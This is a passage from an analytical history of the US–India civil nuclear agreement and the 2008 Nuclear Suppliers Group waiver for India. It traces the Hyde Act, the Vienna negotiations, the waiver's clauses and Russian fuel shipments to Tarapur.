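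The administration dropped demanding conditions when they threatened its partnership with India, and these concessions are better evidence of its priorities than its speeches. According to Einhorn, it asked India before the July statement to stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and India refused. It then asked India to put most of its nuclear facilities under safeguards, including its fast breeder reactors, which are well suited to making bomb-grade plutonium. It dropped that request too, because it did not want Bush's visit to Delhi in March 2006 to look like a failure. Joseph told the Senate that insisting on a halt to production, or on ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, would probably be a "deal breaker".

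The administration also chose to exempt India alone. Einhorn suggested that Congress instead open nuclear trade to any state outside the NPT that met criteria such as effective export controls and a moratorium on testing. Stephen Cohen of the Brookings Institution, who supported the deal, wanted it to grow into a similar "half-way house", and thought that India and Israel would qualify but Pakistan and North Korea would not. So the administration could have written a general rule that still excluded Pakistan. Burns preferred a law specific to India. He cited India's "strategic position in the world", its non-proliferation record and its energy needs, and said such a law would reassure the Indian government of a long-term commitment.

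All this supports Davis's view that powerful states bend rules for strategic partners, but alignment cannot be the whole explanation. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research project on nuclear arms control, pointed out that Pakistan was more useful than India to the American campaigns in Afghanistan and against al-Qaeda. Israel was a much closer ally and, by his account, also wanted nuclear cooperation, but neither country was offered a deal like India's. President Clinton had also wanted better relations with India, but he first tried to set the nuclear dispute aside and then pressed India to give up its weapons.

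Milhollin himself attributed the agreement to commercial motives. He quoted Rice's remark that it had been "crafted with the private sector firmly in mind", and noted that she had cited a Boeing contract worth $13 billion and hopes of reactor sales. He thought India's market for fighter aircraft was the larger opportunity.

Reactor sales alone are a weak motive for the deal. Rice expected nuclear trade with India to create 3,000 to 5,000 direct American jobs, and any change in the Group's rules would let Russia and France compete for the same orders. Milhollin himself recalled that American companies had sold China no reactors after a similar agreement in the 1980s. Arms sales are a stronger motive, but they are hard to separate from alignment, because a country that buys American fighter aircraft also ties its air force to the United States.

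The energy case was weaker still on the American side. Michael Green, a White House official, said at the July 2005 briefing that concern about global warming was one reason for interest in Indian nuclear power. Carter replied to such claims that nuclear plants supplied about 3% of India's electricity and would remain below 10% on even the most extravagant projections, and that most of India's oil went into cars and trucks that did not run on electricity.

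For India, energy was a more serious motive, because its mines could barely supply the reactors it had. When the Group agreed to the exemption, *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) called it a landmark in India's "quest for energy security". India also wanted technology that suppliers had long denied it, and acceptance as a nuclear power. Carter thought India had craved that acceptance most.

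For the Americans, non-proliferation was mainly a threshold that India had to meet. India had no equivalent of A. Q. Khan, and Burns gave that sort of reason for refusing Pakistan a similar deal. The United States had sanctioned two Indian nuclear scientists in 2004 over their activities in Iran, but India's record was still good enough to defend in Congress. Alignment therefore best explains why the administration made the offer and asked for so little, while India's export record helps explain why the administration could make the offer to India and not to Pakistan.

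The alignment was also largely a hope. Tellis expected India to pursue its own interests and did not expect it to become a treaty ally. India had voted with the United States against Iran at the IAEA in September 2005 and February 2006, which was some evidence of a change. But Carter complained that Washington had made specific concessions up front in return for benefits that were vague and years away. He also asked why it should concede anything for a partnership that served India's interests too.

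### Fourteen reactors out of twenty-two

During Bush's visit in March 2006, the two governments agreed on how India would divide its nuclear programme. India would place 14 of its 22 operating or planned power reactors under safeguards and keep the other eight outside, along with its fast breeders. India alone would decide whether each future reactor was civil or military.

The plan added safeguards at only eight of the 14 reactors. Four were already under safeguards, and two more that Russia was building would have come under them in any case.

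India had a reason to declare more reactors civil over time. The NPT bars its parties from fuelling reactors outside safeguards, as Rice confirmed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006), so India would have to open any reactor it wanted to run on imported uranium to inspectors. Srivastava predicted in *NSG Waiver for India* (2008) that India would build all its future power reactors as civil ones, which would eventually bring about 90% of its facilities under safeguards, though the plan did not require this.

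### The case for the deal and the case against it

Supporters presented the added inspections as a gain for non-proliferation. Einhorn replied that the percentage of reactors under safeguards was strategically meaningless, because a state that can openly make weapons material in other reactors does not need to divert any from civil ones. By his estimate, two or three large reactors outside safeguards could make enough plutonium for more than 50 weapons a year. Milhollin compared India to a counterfeiter with 22 rooms who invites the police to search 14 of them. He also worried that the visits would occupy inspectors needed in places such as Iran. The State Department conceded that the IAEA had not budgeted for the extra work.

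Their criticism holds if the inspections were meant to limit India's arsenal. The inspections did serve the narrower purpose of giving suppliers the assurance they needed under the NPT that their own fuel and equipment would stay out of the weapons programme.

Supporters had a stronger argument, which was that the old policy had failed. Srivastava called asking India to join the NPT "a dead end" because India would not disarm to do so. Einhorn agreed that refusing to trade would not bring India into the treaty. As a condition of trade, he and Gallucci instead wanted India to stop producing fissile material for weapons. Under their proposal, India would keep its existing weapons but have to choose between importing fuel and enlarging its arsenal.

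Rice answered that India would never accept a cap that left out China and Pakistan. Einhorn proposed a joint moratorium to meet this objection. The United States, Britain, France and Russia had already stopped production, China was believed to have done so, and India and the United States could try to persuade Pakistan to join them. The administration continued to support a treaty in principle but would not delay trade for it. India had refused to stop alone, but whether it would have joined a wider moratorium is unknown, because the administration settled before a summit deadline without making trade depend on such a moratorium.

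Critics also argued that imported fuel would indirectly help India make bombs. India's uranium ore was poor and costly to mine, and the country struggled to produce enough for both power stations and weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that the mines yield 300 tonnes a year and the safeguarded reactors use 200, leaving 100 for everything else. If India imports those 200 tonnes instead, all 300 tonnes it mines become available to the unsafeguarded reactors. Inspectors would find nothing wrong, because all the imported fuel would have stayed in the civil programme.

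Rice replied that nothing foreign suppliers provided would add to India's military stockpile. That answers the charge that India would divert imported material to weapons, but not the charge that imported fuel would free its own uranium for them. Tellis had a better reply to the second charge. In a separate calculation, he estimated that the eight unsafeguarded reactors, fed from India's known uranium reserves, could produce at least 12,135 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. At about 6 kilograms a weapon, that is enough for some 2,000 weapons, far more than any Indian analyst had proposed. On his figures, a uranium shortage was not what kept the arsenal small.

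Tellis estimated India's total uranium reserves, while Einhorn was concerned with how much India could mine each year, so both can be right. Imports would do little to raise the eventual size of India's arsenal, but they would free India from choosing between electricity and weapons in the years when mining lagged behind demand. The critics could show that the deal would let India make more weapons material without giving up electricity, but they could not show in 2006 that India would do so.

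The other main objection was that an exception for India would weaken the rule for everyone. Gallucci asked how the United States would refuse a similar deal to Brazil, Argentina or South Korea if one of them decided to build nuclear weapons. Milhollin argued that export controls had worked because they did not favour particular countries, and that China would now relax them for Pakistan, and Russia would do so for Iran.

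Rice said it was not credible to compare India with Iran or North Korea, which were violating their obligations to the IAEA. Her reply does not address Gallucci's examples, which were friendly countries with good records.

Carter offered a more useful defence. He thought that the exception would hardly affect North Korea or Iran, whose programmes had deeper causes, and that India's thirty years of exclusion had shown other governments that building a bomb had serious consequences. He expected the most damage among loyal supporters of the NPT, whose exporters were giving up sales to enforce it and who might now make their own exceptions, but he judged that damage manageable.

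### The Hyde Act and the 123 agreement

American law has a rule similar to the Group's. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States can export reactors or fuel to a country only if the two have a cooperation agreement, and an agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state must require full-scope safeguards. The president can exempt an agreement from that requirement, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it.

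The administration asked Congress to reverse this procedure for India, so that an agreement would take effect after 90 days unless Congress voted to stop it. Since the president could veto a resolution of disapproval, opponents would have needed a two-thirds majority in both houses to block an agreement. Members of both parties had reservations. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, expected to support the deal but complained that the administration had lobbied senators more than it had worked with them.

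In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed an agreement without full-scope safeguards but still required Congress to vote to approve it. The president also had to certify India's progress on its commitments. Under American law, nuclear trade would stop if India tested another weapon, unless the president intervened.

The two governments finished negotiating their "123 agreement" in July 2007. According to Srivastava, the United States kept the right to end cooperation after an Indian test, but the two sides would first consult for up to 12 months on whether the test justified doing so. India wanted the chance to explain a test that followed one by China or Pakistan. Under the Hyde Act, by contrast, a test would normally end trade, and politicians in each country could cite the text that suited them.

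### Singh's coalition and the inspection agreement

The agreement nearly brought down the Indian government. Singh depended in parliament on communist parties that objected to closer ties with the United States and accused him of giving in to American "imperialism". The main opposition party, the Hindu nationalist BJP, accused him of compromising India's sovereignty. The communists withdrew their support in July 2008, and on 22 July Singh survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256.

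The communists thus fought the deal for much the same reason that Bush wanted it. Singh's willingness to risk his government was what Koremenos and colleagues call a costly signal. It showed the Americans that he valued the relationship, but gave them little evidence about whether a later Indian government would test a weapon.

On 1 August the IAEA's 35-member board approved India's safeguards agreement, which followed the agency's older system for particular facilities. Once safeguards applied to a plant, they would remain until India and the IAEA jointly found that it was no longer usable for nuclear work. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements, which generally allow them to withdraw facilities from inspection when they choose. The United States had told India it would not accept such an agreement, and other members of the Group had objected that one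 would amount to recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state.

The agreement did not settle which plants those would be. India had published a list but was not obliged to follow it, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. When Bush sent the 123 agreement to Congress on 10 September, he certified that India had filed its declaration of facilities with the IAEA. Eight days later an IAEA spokeswoman said India had "not yet" done so. Congress dealt with the missing declaration by requiring only that the eventual list not be "materially inconsistent" with the plan India had shown its parliament in May 2006.

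### The dispute over fuel

India had accepted permanent inspection of its civil reactors and wanted a permanent supply of fuel in return, since Canada had cut it off after 1974. In March 2006 the United States gave it assurances of supply and endorsed a strategic reserve of fuel. India could also take "corrective measures" if foreign supplies stopped. Biden complained the next month that the administration had not explained what any of these phrases meant.

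It was unclear whether the assurances would hold if India itself caused the interruption by testing a weapon. A condition that ends trade after a test deters testing only if losing the trade would hurt. If India had several years of fuel in store, or an American promise to find it other suppliers, a future government could test and keep its reactors running while foreign anger faded. More complete assurances would therefore weaken the deterrent.

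The House Committee on Foreign Affairs sent the administration written questions about this in October 2007. The administration replied in January 2008 that the assurances were not meant "to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". It asked the committee to keep the answers closely held, and the committee did so for eight months.

Howard Berman, the committee's chairman, released the answers on 2 September 2008, days before the Group decided. Singh's opponents accused his government of falsely conveying that the assurances would protect India's fuel supply even after a nuclear test. The answers changed little for American lawmakers because they were consistent with the Hyde Act, but in India they exposed an ambiguity that had helped both governments win support for the deal at home.

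### The votes in Congress

The Group adopted the India waiver on 6 September, and the administration then pressed Congress to act before its session ended. The Hyde Act required a 30-day wait, which congressional leaders agreed to skip.

Some members of Congress tried to add conditions. Senator Russell Feingold proposed holding up the agreement until the Group banned enrichment and reprocessing exports to states outside the NPT, but the Senate committee rejected this by 15 to 4. Berman obtained a softer commitment from Rice, who promised, in exchange for a quick vote in the House, to make such a ban the administration's "highest priority" at the Group's next meeting in November.

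The House approved the agreement by 298 to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October. Before the final vote, senators rejected an amendment by Byron Dorgan and Jeff Bingaman that would have made it explicit policy to end nuclear trade if India tested. The bill's managers called it unnecessary. Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, told the Senate that "if India resumes testing, the 123 agreement is over." But American law bound only American exporters. France and Russia were waiting to sign their own reactor deals, and for them the consequences of an Indian test depended on what the Group had written into the waiver.

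## The Vienna negotiation of 2008 and what the waiver says

### The six objectors

The Group met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August 2008 to consider an American draft of the India waiver. The draft let members sell to India's safeguarded civil facilities without demanding full-scope safeguards, and it did not require them to stop if India tested a weapon. American diplomats had lobbied for it beforehand, jointly with the British in Lisbon, according to a cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008). India had no seat at the meeting, but *India holds special briefing for NSG members* (Vaidyanathan, 2008) reports that its foreign secretary, Shiv Shankar Menon, led a separate briefing for members on the first day.

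Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland replied with a joint statement. Siddharth Varadarajan, who covered the talks for the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*, obtained and published a copy, in *NSG statement by the ‘Gang of Six’* (2008). The six accepted that India needed energy and said their amendments should not affect peaceful cooperation. Bidwai (2008), in *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver*, summarises their demands as a periodic review of India's compliance with its promises, no sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology, and an end to nuclear trade if India tested again.

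The six added that all their substantive amendments used concepts already found in Security Council resolutions, members' own laws or existing supply agreements. This was awkward for the United States because the Hyde Act already set a rule for American trade with India after a nuclear test, and the six were largely asking other suppliers to follow the same rule.

None of the six sold power reactors, so they had little to gain from the Indian market. Their stated objection was that the waiver would be unfair to states that had kept the rules. According to another cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* series, Phil Goff, New Zealand's disarmament minister, told the American ambassador the day before the meeting that other countries had given up nuclear programmes and signed the NPT. He said that exempting India raised the prospect of a double standard. The ambassador warned him that India might shelve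 the deal if the Group asked for too much.

The objectors had support from other governments. In a statement carried by Scoop, Goff said that around 50 amendments had been proposed and that many countries had spoken in favour of changes. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which campaigned against the exemption, said more than 15 governments were seeking real conditions. RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) reported that the participants agreed only to meet again.

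The United States then pressed India to accept stronger terms, and India refused most of them. The second draft, dated 31 August, added that members would tell one another about their nuclear cooperation with India and could call a special consultation if circumstances required it. Kimball (2008), in *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Is Inadequate*, called these additions cosmetic and pointed out that the Group's guidelines already allowed a special meeting after a nuclear test. He thought a decision that week highly unlikely.

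### Germany's suggestion and the Indian statement

The Group reconvened on 4 September, two days after Howard Berman released the Bush administration's answers on fuel supply. New Zealand and Ireland asked why the Group should settle for less than US law required. By that night the Americans were telling the Indian delegation that the going was "tough to impossible" and that it should be ready to compromise, according to *Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan, 2008). One Indian official spoke of walking out.

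Germany, which chaired the Group, had been suggesting a way round the dispute for at least a month. Viktor Elbling, a German foreign ministry official, proposed that India issue its own statement on non-proliferation. The members could then respond to India's promises without India having to accept conditions from them. In mid-August the German foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, put the idea to his Indian counterpart, Pranab Mukherjee. India was wary of anything that linked trade to its promises, so it first sent a letter to Steinmeier alone. The Germans liked it and asked India to send a similar letter to every member.

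Menon drafted the resulting text, which went out in Mukherjee's name on 5 September. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) reaffirmed India's "voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. India would also work for a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, and would not be a source of enrichment and reprocessing technology. For its civil facilities, it would sign an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA wider rights of information and access.

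Almost all of India's statement repeated existing policy. In *India Gets NSG Waiver*, the arms control scholar Lewis (2008) judged the passage on testing "not much beyond the standard boilerplate". In the terms used by Koremenos and colleagues, the statement was a poor signal, because an Indian government that planned to test in five years could have issued it as easily as one that did not.

Even so, a European diplomat called the circulation of India's formal statement the turning point of the meeting, probably because it gave hesitant governments something to show for their objections. Goff told New Zealanders that the statement had addressed their concerns "to a significant degree", according to Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008). Ireland and several others refused to accept a declaration in place of an explicit condition.

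India also used the statement for its own purposes. Mukherjee mentioned an Indian working paper at the United Nations that called for eliminating all nuclear weapons within a fixed period. An Indian official told Varadarajan that if a member later questioned India's record, India could ask why that member was not supporting India's disarmament proposal. Mukherjee also wrote that India wanted to take part in nuclear trade "as a supplier nation", particularly for thorium-based fuel.

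### How the last objectors gave way

On 5 September the plenary split into small committees, each dealing with a separate dispute. The Americans took each new wording to the Indians, who accepted it, changed it or refused it. India therefore negotiated the terms of its own exemption almost as if it were a member.

The hardest question was whether trade should end automatically after an Indian nuclear test. India opposed this, as did Russia and France, which did not want a committee to make such a decision for them. Without Russian and French opposition, the six would have faced only India and the United States, whose own law contained a similar rule.

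India's refusal showed that it valued the option of testing, but not how likely it was to test. Even if it had no plan to test, India wanted to be free to answer a Chinese or Pakistani test, and Singh faced accusations at home of giving up sovereignty.

Norway, the Netherlands and others then proposed that the waiver refer to Mukherjee's statement. India had not wanted the statement attached to the decision, but it accepted a short reference, and it approved a final draft shortly before 11.30 p.m. The Netherlands and Norway dropped their objections, and Switzerland followed by about one in the morning.

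Sources disagree about which countries were still holding out when the meeting adjourned. Srivastava names only Austria and Ireland, and writes that New Zealand had already accepted the text. Varadarajan lists Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China in one article and adds Japan in another. Varadarajan's account is more convincing on New Zealand, because RNZ's *Government defends Indian nuclear deal* (2008) reported that Goff grouped New Zealand with Ireland and Austria when he explained why they had to accept a compromise.

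The United States pressed the remaining governments overnight. Varadarajan describes a series of *démarches*, or formal diplomatic representations, sent almost in real time. Condoleezza Rice answered "A lot" when asked how many calls she had made (Rice, in *Remarks En Route to Algiers, Algeria*). One European diplomat said that his government and others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". Kimball told Bidwai that the Americans appeared to have used "nasty threats", but he presented this as an inference from the outcome and gave no example.

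A senior Indian official offered a simpler explanation. The holdouts would be a problem as long as they stayed together, he said, "but we also knew none of them wanted to be the last man standing." Any one of them could have stopped the waiver, but a government that did so alone would have had to answer to both the United States and India, and each defection increased the pressure on those who remained.

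The reluctant governments also received assurances during the committee talks that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that members would consider whether India was keeping its promises before approving any sale (Varadarajan, in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*). The same diplomat who complained of pressure said these assurances were the main reason his country agreed. According to the Arms Control Association, members also expected the Group to restrict enrichment and reprocessing exports to all states outside the NPT, so a ban for India alone seemed less necessary. The Group did not agree on that rule until 2011.

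The plenary resumed on the morning of 6 September and reached consensus at 11.56. According to the Indian official, New Zealand was the last to agree. Another diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with "complete silence".

Davis and Pratt find that alliances matter less where entry needs a supermajority or unanimous consent. The Vienna outcome qualifies that finding, because a powerful sponsor prevailed under a consensus rule. However, the decision concerned an exemption rather than entry, and the opponents were mostly small states with no rival candidate.

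### Conflicting accounts of China

China's part in the negotiation remains disputed. India's national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, said that President Hu Jintao and Premier Wen Jiabao had promised that China "would not be a problem", and that China had then sided with the sceptics (Dawn's *India disappointed by China’s role*). The Chinese foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, said he was "shocked" by such reports. He said China had settled its policy long before and had told India of its support before the Group reached consensus.

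China did tell India beforehand, but with little notice. *Why China did what it did at NSG* (Varadarajan 2008) reports that China decided at 1 p.m. Beijing time on 6 September, which was 7 a.m. in Vienna and about five hours before the end. The late decision is hard to reconcile with a long-settled policy of support, unless the policy was to wait and see whether the six would succeed.

The diplomats who spoke to Varadarajan disagreed about China's role. One from the six said China gave "quiet but clear support" to their proposals and suggested many small changes, apparently to cause delay. He believed China hoped India would walk away and the six would take the blame. Diplomats from other countries found the Chinese moderate. Some thought China mainly resented the Americans for not consulting it earlier and held out to teach them a lesson. A diplomat from the six did not accept that this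 fully explained China's behaviour.

China also proposed wording that might open the way for "other States", which the other members took to mean Pakistan, to seek a similar waiver. This was the kind of counter-demand that Davis's account predicts. Nearly all the other members opposed it, including the six, who disliked having one exemption and did not want a second.

Two senior Chinese diplomats left the meeting around midnight on 5 September. A junior colleague stayed in the main room, and other Chinese officials remained in the American-led consultations. Srivastava's claim that the Chinese delegation missed the final day is probably wrong, because Varadarajan and Kimball list China among the governments that made statements when the Group adopted the waiver.

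Several sources report that President Bush telephoned Hu during the night, but the evidence is thin. On the Saturday morning, Varadarajan (2008), in *NSG Update @ 1050 on Saturday*, could find only one Indian television channel reporting a "possible" call, with no confirmation. Bidwai, citing Indian media, wrote that the call "did the trick", and Lewis also thought a direct appeal from Bush had apparently been needed. An anonymous commenter on Varadarajan's website said the Indian channel NDTV had reported that the call backfired and that the Chinese then left the meeting. Varadarajan later referred to the call as a fact, but thought it had more to do with soothing Chinese pride than with pressure.

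India had also made a démarche to China that night, by telephone to the Chinese ambassador in Delhi. When China agreed, it told India directly, not the United States. A call from Bush may have helped, but these accounts do not establish that it changed China's decision.

### What the members noted and what they allowed

The Group's 45 governments adopted the waiver by consensus, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). Germany sent the waiver to the IAEA, which circulated it on 19 September (IAEA, *Communication dated 10 September 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of Germany*, 2008). The official text is the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008).

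Paragraph 1 is a preamble about the aims of non-proliferation, and it ends by noting India's energy needs. In paragraph 2 the members "have taken note of steps that India has voluntarily taken". They list seven:

- separating its civil nuclear facilities in phases, under its published separation plan, and declaring them to the IAEA;
- obtaining the IAEA board's approval for its safeguards agreement;
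- committing to an additional protocol for the civil facilities;
- keeping enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it, and supporting international efforts to limit its spread;
- setting up effective national export controls;
- bringing its control lists and guidelines into line with the Group's and committing to adhere to the Group's guidelines;
- continuing its moratorium on tests and its readiness to work for a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons.

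The word "voluntarily" suited India, since a government can argue that it has no obligation to continue a step it took voluntarily. But the item that most limits India's freedom cites an IAEA document, GOV/1621. Kimball (2008), a clause-by-clause reading issued the same day, interprets this reference to mean that India cannot end safeguards on its own, and adds that the Indian government had suggested otherwise to its parliament.

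The opening of paragraph 3 connects these promises to the permission to trade. The members adopt their policy "Based on the commitments and actions mentioned above", which India had reiterated on 5 September. The objectors could say that the moratorium was part of the basis for the exemption, so a nuclear test would remove that basis. India could answer that a basis is only a reason for adopting a policy, and that the members had not written that the policy would lapse if the reason disappeared.

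The same sentence contains the phrase "without prejudice to national positions thereon". Argentina and Brazil obtained it for reasons that had little to do with India. Both wanted their own enrichment and reprocessing capability, and they did not accept that restricting these technologies was a non-proliferation measure. Without the phrase, they might have seemed to endorse India's promise to help limit the spread of these technologies.

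Indian officials regarded the phrase as an unexpected gain. They thought it weakened the link to India's promises and let a friendly supplier make its own judgement if others demanded an end to trade. But the phrase equally allows critical governments to keep the national position that the moratorium is a condition of trade.

Under paragraph 3(a), members "may transfer" trigger-list items and related technology to India for peaceful purposes and for use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. This sets aside the Group's requirement of full-scope safeguards, but every other condition in the guidelines still applies. Paragraph 3(b) gives a similar permission for dual-use goods.

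Paragraph 3(a) of the waiver allows sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, which urge suppliers to "exercise restraint" towards any buyer. A supplier could therefore have sold India an enrichment plant without breaking the waiver, although it would have had to defend the sale as restrained. The text did not include the assurance that nobody intended such a sale.

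Under paragraph 3(c), members must tell one another at each plenary which transfers of trigger-list items to India they have approved, but they are only "invited" to share information about their bilateral agreements. The reporting duty covers what members sell but not whether India has kept its promises, so it only partly met the demand for periodic review.

In paragraph 3(d), the members ask the Group's chairman to consult with India. In paragraph 3(e), they commit to stay in contact about the implementation of "all aspects" of the waiver, which would include India's promises. If any member thinks that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", all members "will meet, and then act in accordance with paragraph 16 of the Guidelines". The waiver contains no explicit provision on what happens if India conducts a nuclear test.

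Under paragraph 4, which concerns India's adherence to the guidelines, the chairman is to consult India about changes to them. The members also state that this consultation will make it easier for India to carry out the changes. Some members made a determined attempt to delete that statement, but India kept it in the text. It lets India argue that the Group cannot expect it to follow new rules that the Group has not discussed with it, but it does not give India a vote.

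### What each side won

The successive drafts show where bargaining changed the waiver. The table draws on the drafts collected in an Indian blog post, *Comparison of the NSG drafts and what is it for India* (2008), and on the waiver as adopted.

| Subject | American draft, March 2006 | First American draft, August 2008 | Waiver, 6 September 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's standing | "Contributing partner" in non-proliferation; members "welcome" its efforts | The same | Members "have taken note" of its voluntary steps |
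| Link between promises and sales | Seller must be satisfied that India still meets all its commitments | "In view of the above" | "Based on" the commitments, "without prejudice to national positions" |
| Enrichment and reprocessing sales | General guidelines apply | General guidelines apply | General guidelines apply, with express mention of the paragraphs on restraint |
| Reporting of sales | None | None | At each plenary |
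| Consultation among members | None specified | Regular contact about the guidelines | Contact about all aspects of the waiver; a meeting if any member calls for one |
| India's voice in changing the guidelines | None | "Participation" in decisions on amendments | Consultation with the chairman |

India's largest gain came before the Vienna meetings. The March 2006 draft let a member sell only "as long as" it was satisfied that India continued to meet its commitments, including the moratorium on testing. Each seller would have made that judgement itself, but none could easily have claimed to be satisfied after a test, so in practice the condition would have come close to the automatic end to trade that the six wanted. The condition had gone by August 2008, and it returned in September only as an oral assurance that members would consider India's compliance before each sale.

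The objectors' gains were mostly procedural. In the second draft, the provision for consultations was separate from the reference to paragraph 16. The final version joined them, extended the consultations to every aspect of the waiver and made the meeting compulsory. The six also had "partnership" changed to "cooperation" in paragraph 3(d), because they did not want to call a state outside the NPT a partner of the Group.

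The August draft included a promise to consult all non-members that adhered to the guidelines, "on a non-discriminatory basis", followed by a suggestion that India might participate in decisions about the guidelines. The final text omits that suggestion, so India got less influence than it had sought. However, the final text offers consultation to India alone.

The six states won some review, but they did not get the other two things they had demanded, a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales and an automatic end to trade after a test. The second loss mattered more, because an automatic end to trade would have deterred a test more strongly than anything in the waiver.

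### What would happen after an Indian test

If India tested a nuclear weapon and New Zealand objected, New Zealand could call for consultations without the support of any other member, and paragraph 3(e) would then oblige all members to meet. Under paragraph 16, as Srivastava describes it, the members decide by consensus whether to end cooperation with a buyer that has tested a nuclear device or broken its safeguards agreement.

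The Group had 45 member governments in 2008. If 44 of them want to stop trade with India and one does not, that one can block a collective decision, and the waiver stays in force. The supplier most likely to block it is one with a reactor contract or a fuel order to protect.

Each of the other 44 can still stop its own sales, because the waiver permits trade but does not require it. American law would normally compel the United States to stop. But the remaining supplier could keep selling within the rules, and others might resume sales if they saw it taking their orders. The Soviet Union took Canada's place in the same way after 1974.

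The adopted text favours India because the members need consensus to close the market after a nuclear test, so a single member friendly to India can keep it open. An automatic termination clause would have reversed this advantage. If the exemption had lapsed on the day of a test, the members would have needed consensus to restore it, and New Zealand alone could have kept the market closed.

India would probably still lose American trade if it conducted a test, and it could not know beforehand how many other suppliers would also stop trading with it. Varadarajan noted that Indian officials had watched the American effort on their behalf with some unease, because Washington could one day use the same influence to have the waiver withdrawn. But under the waiver, the consequences of a test depend on the politics at the time, whereas the six had wanted to fix them in advance.

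### How the members read the text

Several governments used national statements to assert terms they had failed to get into the waiver. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India conducted a nuclear test. Japan said that the Group had granted the waiver on the condition that India keep its commitments, and that if India resumed testing "the logical consequence is to terminate trade". Ireland took a similar position and also recorded its understanding that no member "currently intends to transfer to India" enrichment or reprocessing technology.

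Germany made a milder statement, saying it expected India to do more, including ending production of fissile material for weapons. China said it wanted a balance between non-proliferation and wider access to civil nuclear energy. According to Dawn's *China supported Pakistan at NSG*, Yang later said he hoped the Group would "equally address the aspirations of all parties".

Ten days after the decision, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *On the Adoption of the “Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India”* (2008) repeated the view that the exemption was conditional. The commission urged Japan to call strongly on India to respect the purpose of the decision but did not claim that trade would end automatically, which suggests that it expected to rely on persuasion.

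The Indian government described the result differently. Mukherjee announced that India could now resume "full civil nuclear cooperation" with other countries. India held that it kept the right to test, restrained only by a moratorium it had declared itself. Lewis warned that these views could collide, because Indian officials thought they had limited the consequences of a test, while NSG members thought they could still isolate India if it tested.

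India had the better case on procedure. The national statements entered the Group's internal records, but the members did not adopt them and the chairman issued no statement to give them collective weight, so a condition that one government said it expected could not bind the other 44.

The statements matter more as evidence of how the governments that made them would respond to a test. Kimball argued on the day of the decision that most suppliers "very likely would terminate nuclear trade" after a test, whatever the text allowed. That is plausible for Japan, which called termination the logical consequence of a test and would find it hard to keep selling after one. It is less certain for Russia and France, which had opposed an automatic cut-off and are not among the nine governments that Kimball lists as making statements.

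## Russian fuel for India and Chinese reactors for Pakistan

### Fuel for Tarapur

Russia sold nuclear fuel to India even before the 2008 waiver, in 2001 and 2006, both times over the objections of other NSG members. The fuel went to two American-built reactors of 160 MW each at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, which run on low-enriched uranium. India reportedly could not enrich enough uranium to supply them itself.

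Squassoni (2006) traces who fuelled the station in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India*, a report for Congress. The United States stopped after 1980 because its law now required full-scope safeguards. France then supplied the fuel until it adopted the same requirement. China came next because it was outside the Group and so not bound by the 1992 rule. In the 1990s, China was fuelling reactors in India while building one for Pakistan.

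Russia, unlike China, was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group when it supplied fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. In May 2000 President Vladimir Putin amended the Russian decree on nuclear exports to countries without full-scope safeguards. Matthew Rice (2000), in *Russia Reaffirms Nuclear Suppliers Group Commitment*, interpreted this as a renewed commitment to the group's guidelines. By August Russia had reportedly agreed to supply Tarapur. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*, Russia argued that the reactors needed the uranium for their "safe operation", which would bring the sale under the guidelines' safety exception.

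Rediff describes the exception as applying where there are grounds to think that depriving a reactor of fuel could create a nuclear danger. Tarapur fits this poorly, because an operator that runs short of fresh fuel can shut the reactor down, and the used fuel then needs cooling, not more uranium. India's *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs to questions* (2006) defended the second sale by mentioning safety but also "much needed electricity to the western power grid", which is not a safety reason.

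At a meeting in December 2000, the "overwhelming majority" of the Group's members told Russia that the planned sale was inconsistent with its commitments, according to the State Department statement *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker, 2001). The statement gives no exact count, but the Group then had 39 members. Russia shipped the fuel anyway in February 2001. The United States called this a violation and asked Russia to cancel the arrangement, but the Group imposed no penalty.

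Squassoni reports that NSG members objected so strongly that Russia eventually suspended fuel supplies in 2004 and announced in December of that year that it would not refuel Tarapur.

Seven months later Bush and Singh announced their bargain. In their joint statement, the United States promised to encourage its partners to consider fuel for Tarapur "expeditiously". Russia changed its mind and on 27 February 2006 told the Group that it would resume deliveries, again citing safety. A reporter reminded the Indian spokesman that Washington had criticised the 2001 shipment, and the spokesman pointed to the American promise.

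The United States objected to the timing of the fuel supply because it could no longer object to the supply itself. Frontline reported that the State Department said such deals should wait until India had taken certain steps. Russia delivered the fuel by late April, although the United States had asked it to wait until the Group had changed its rules. "It's not good precedent," a senior American official told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn.

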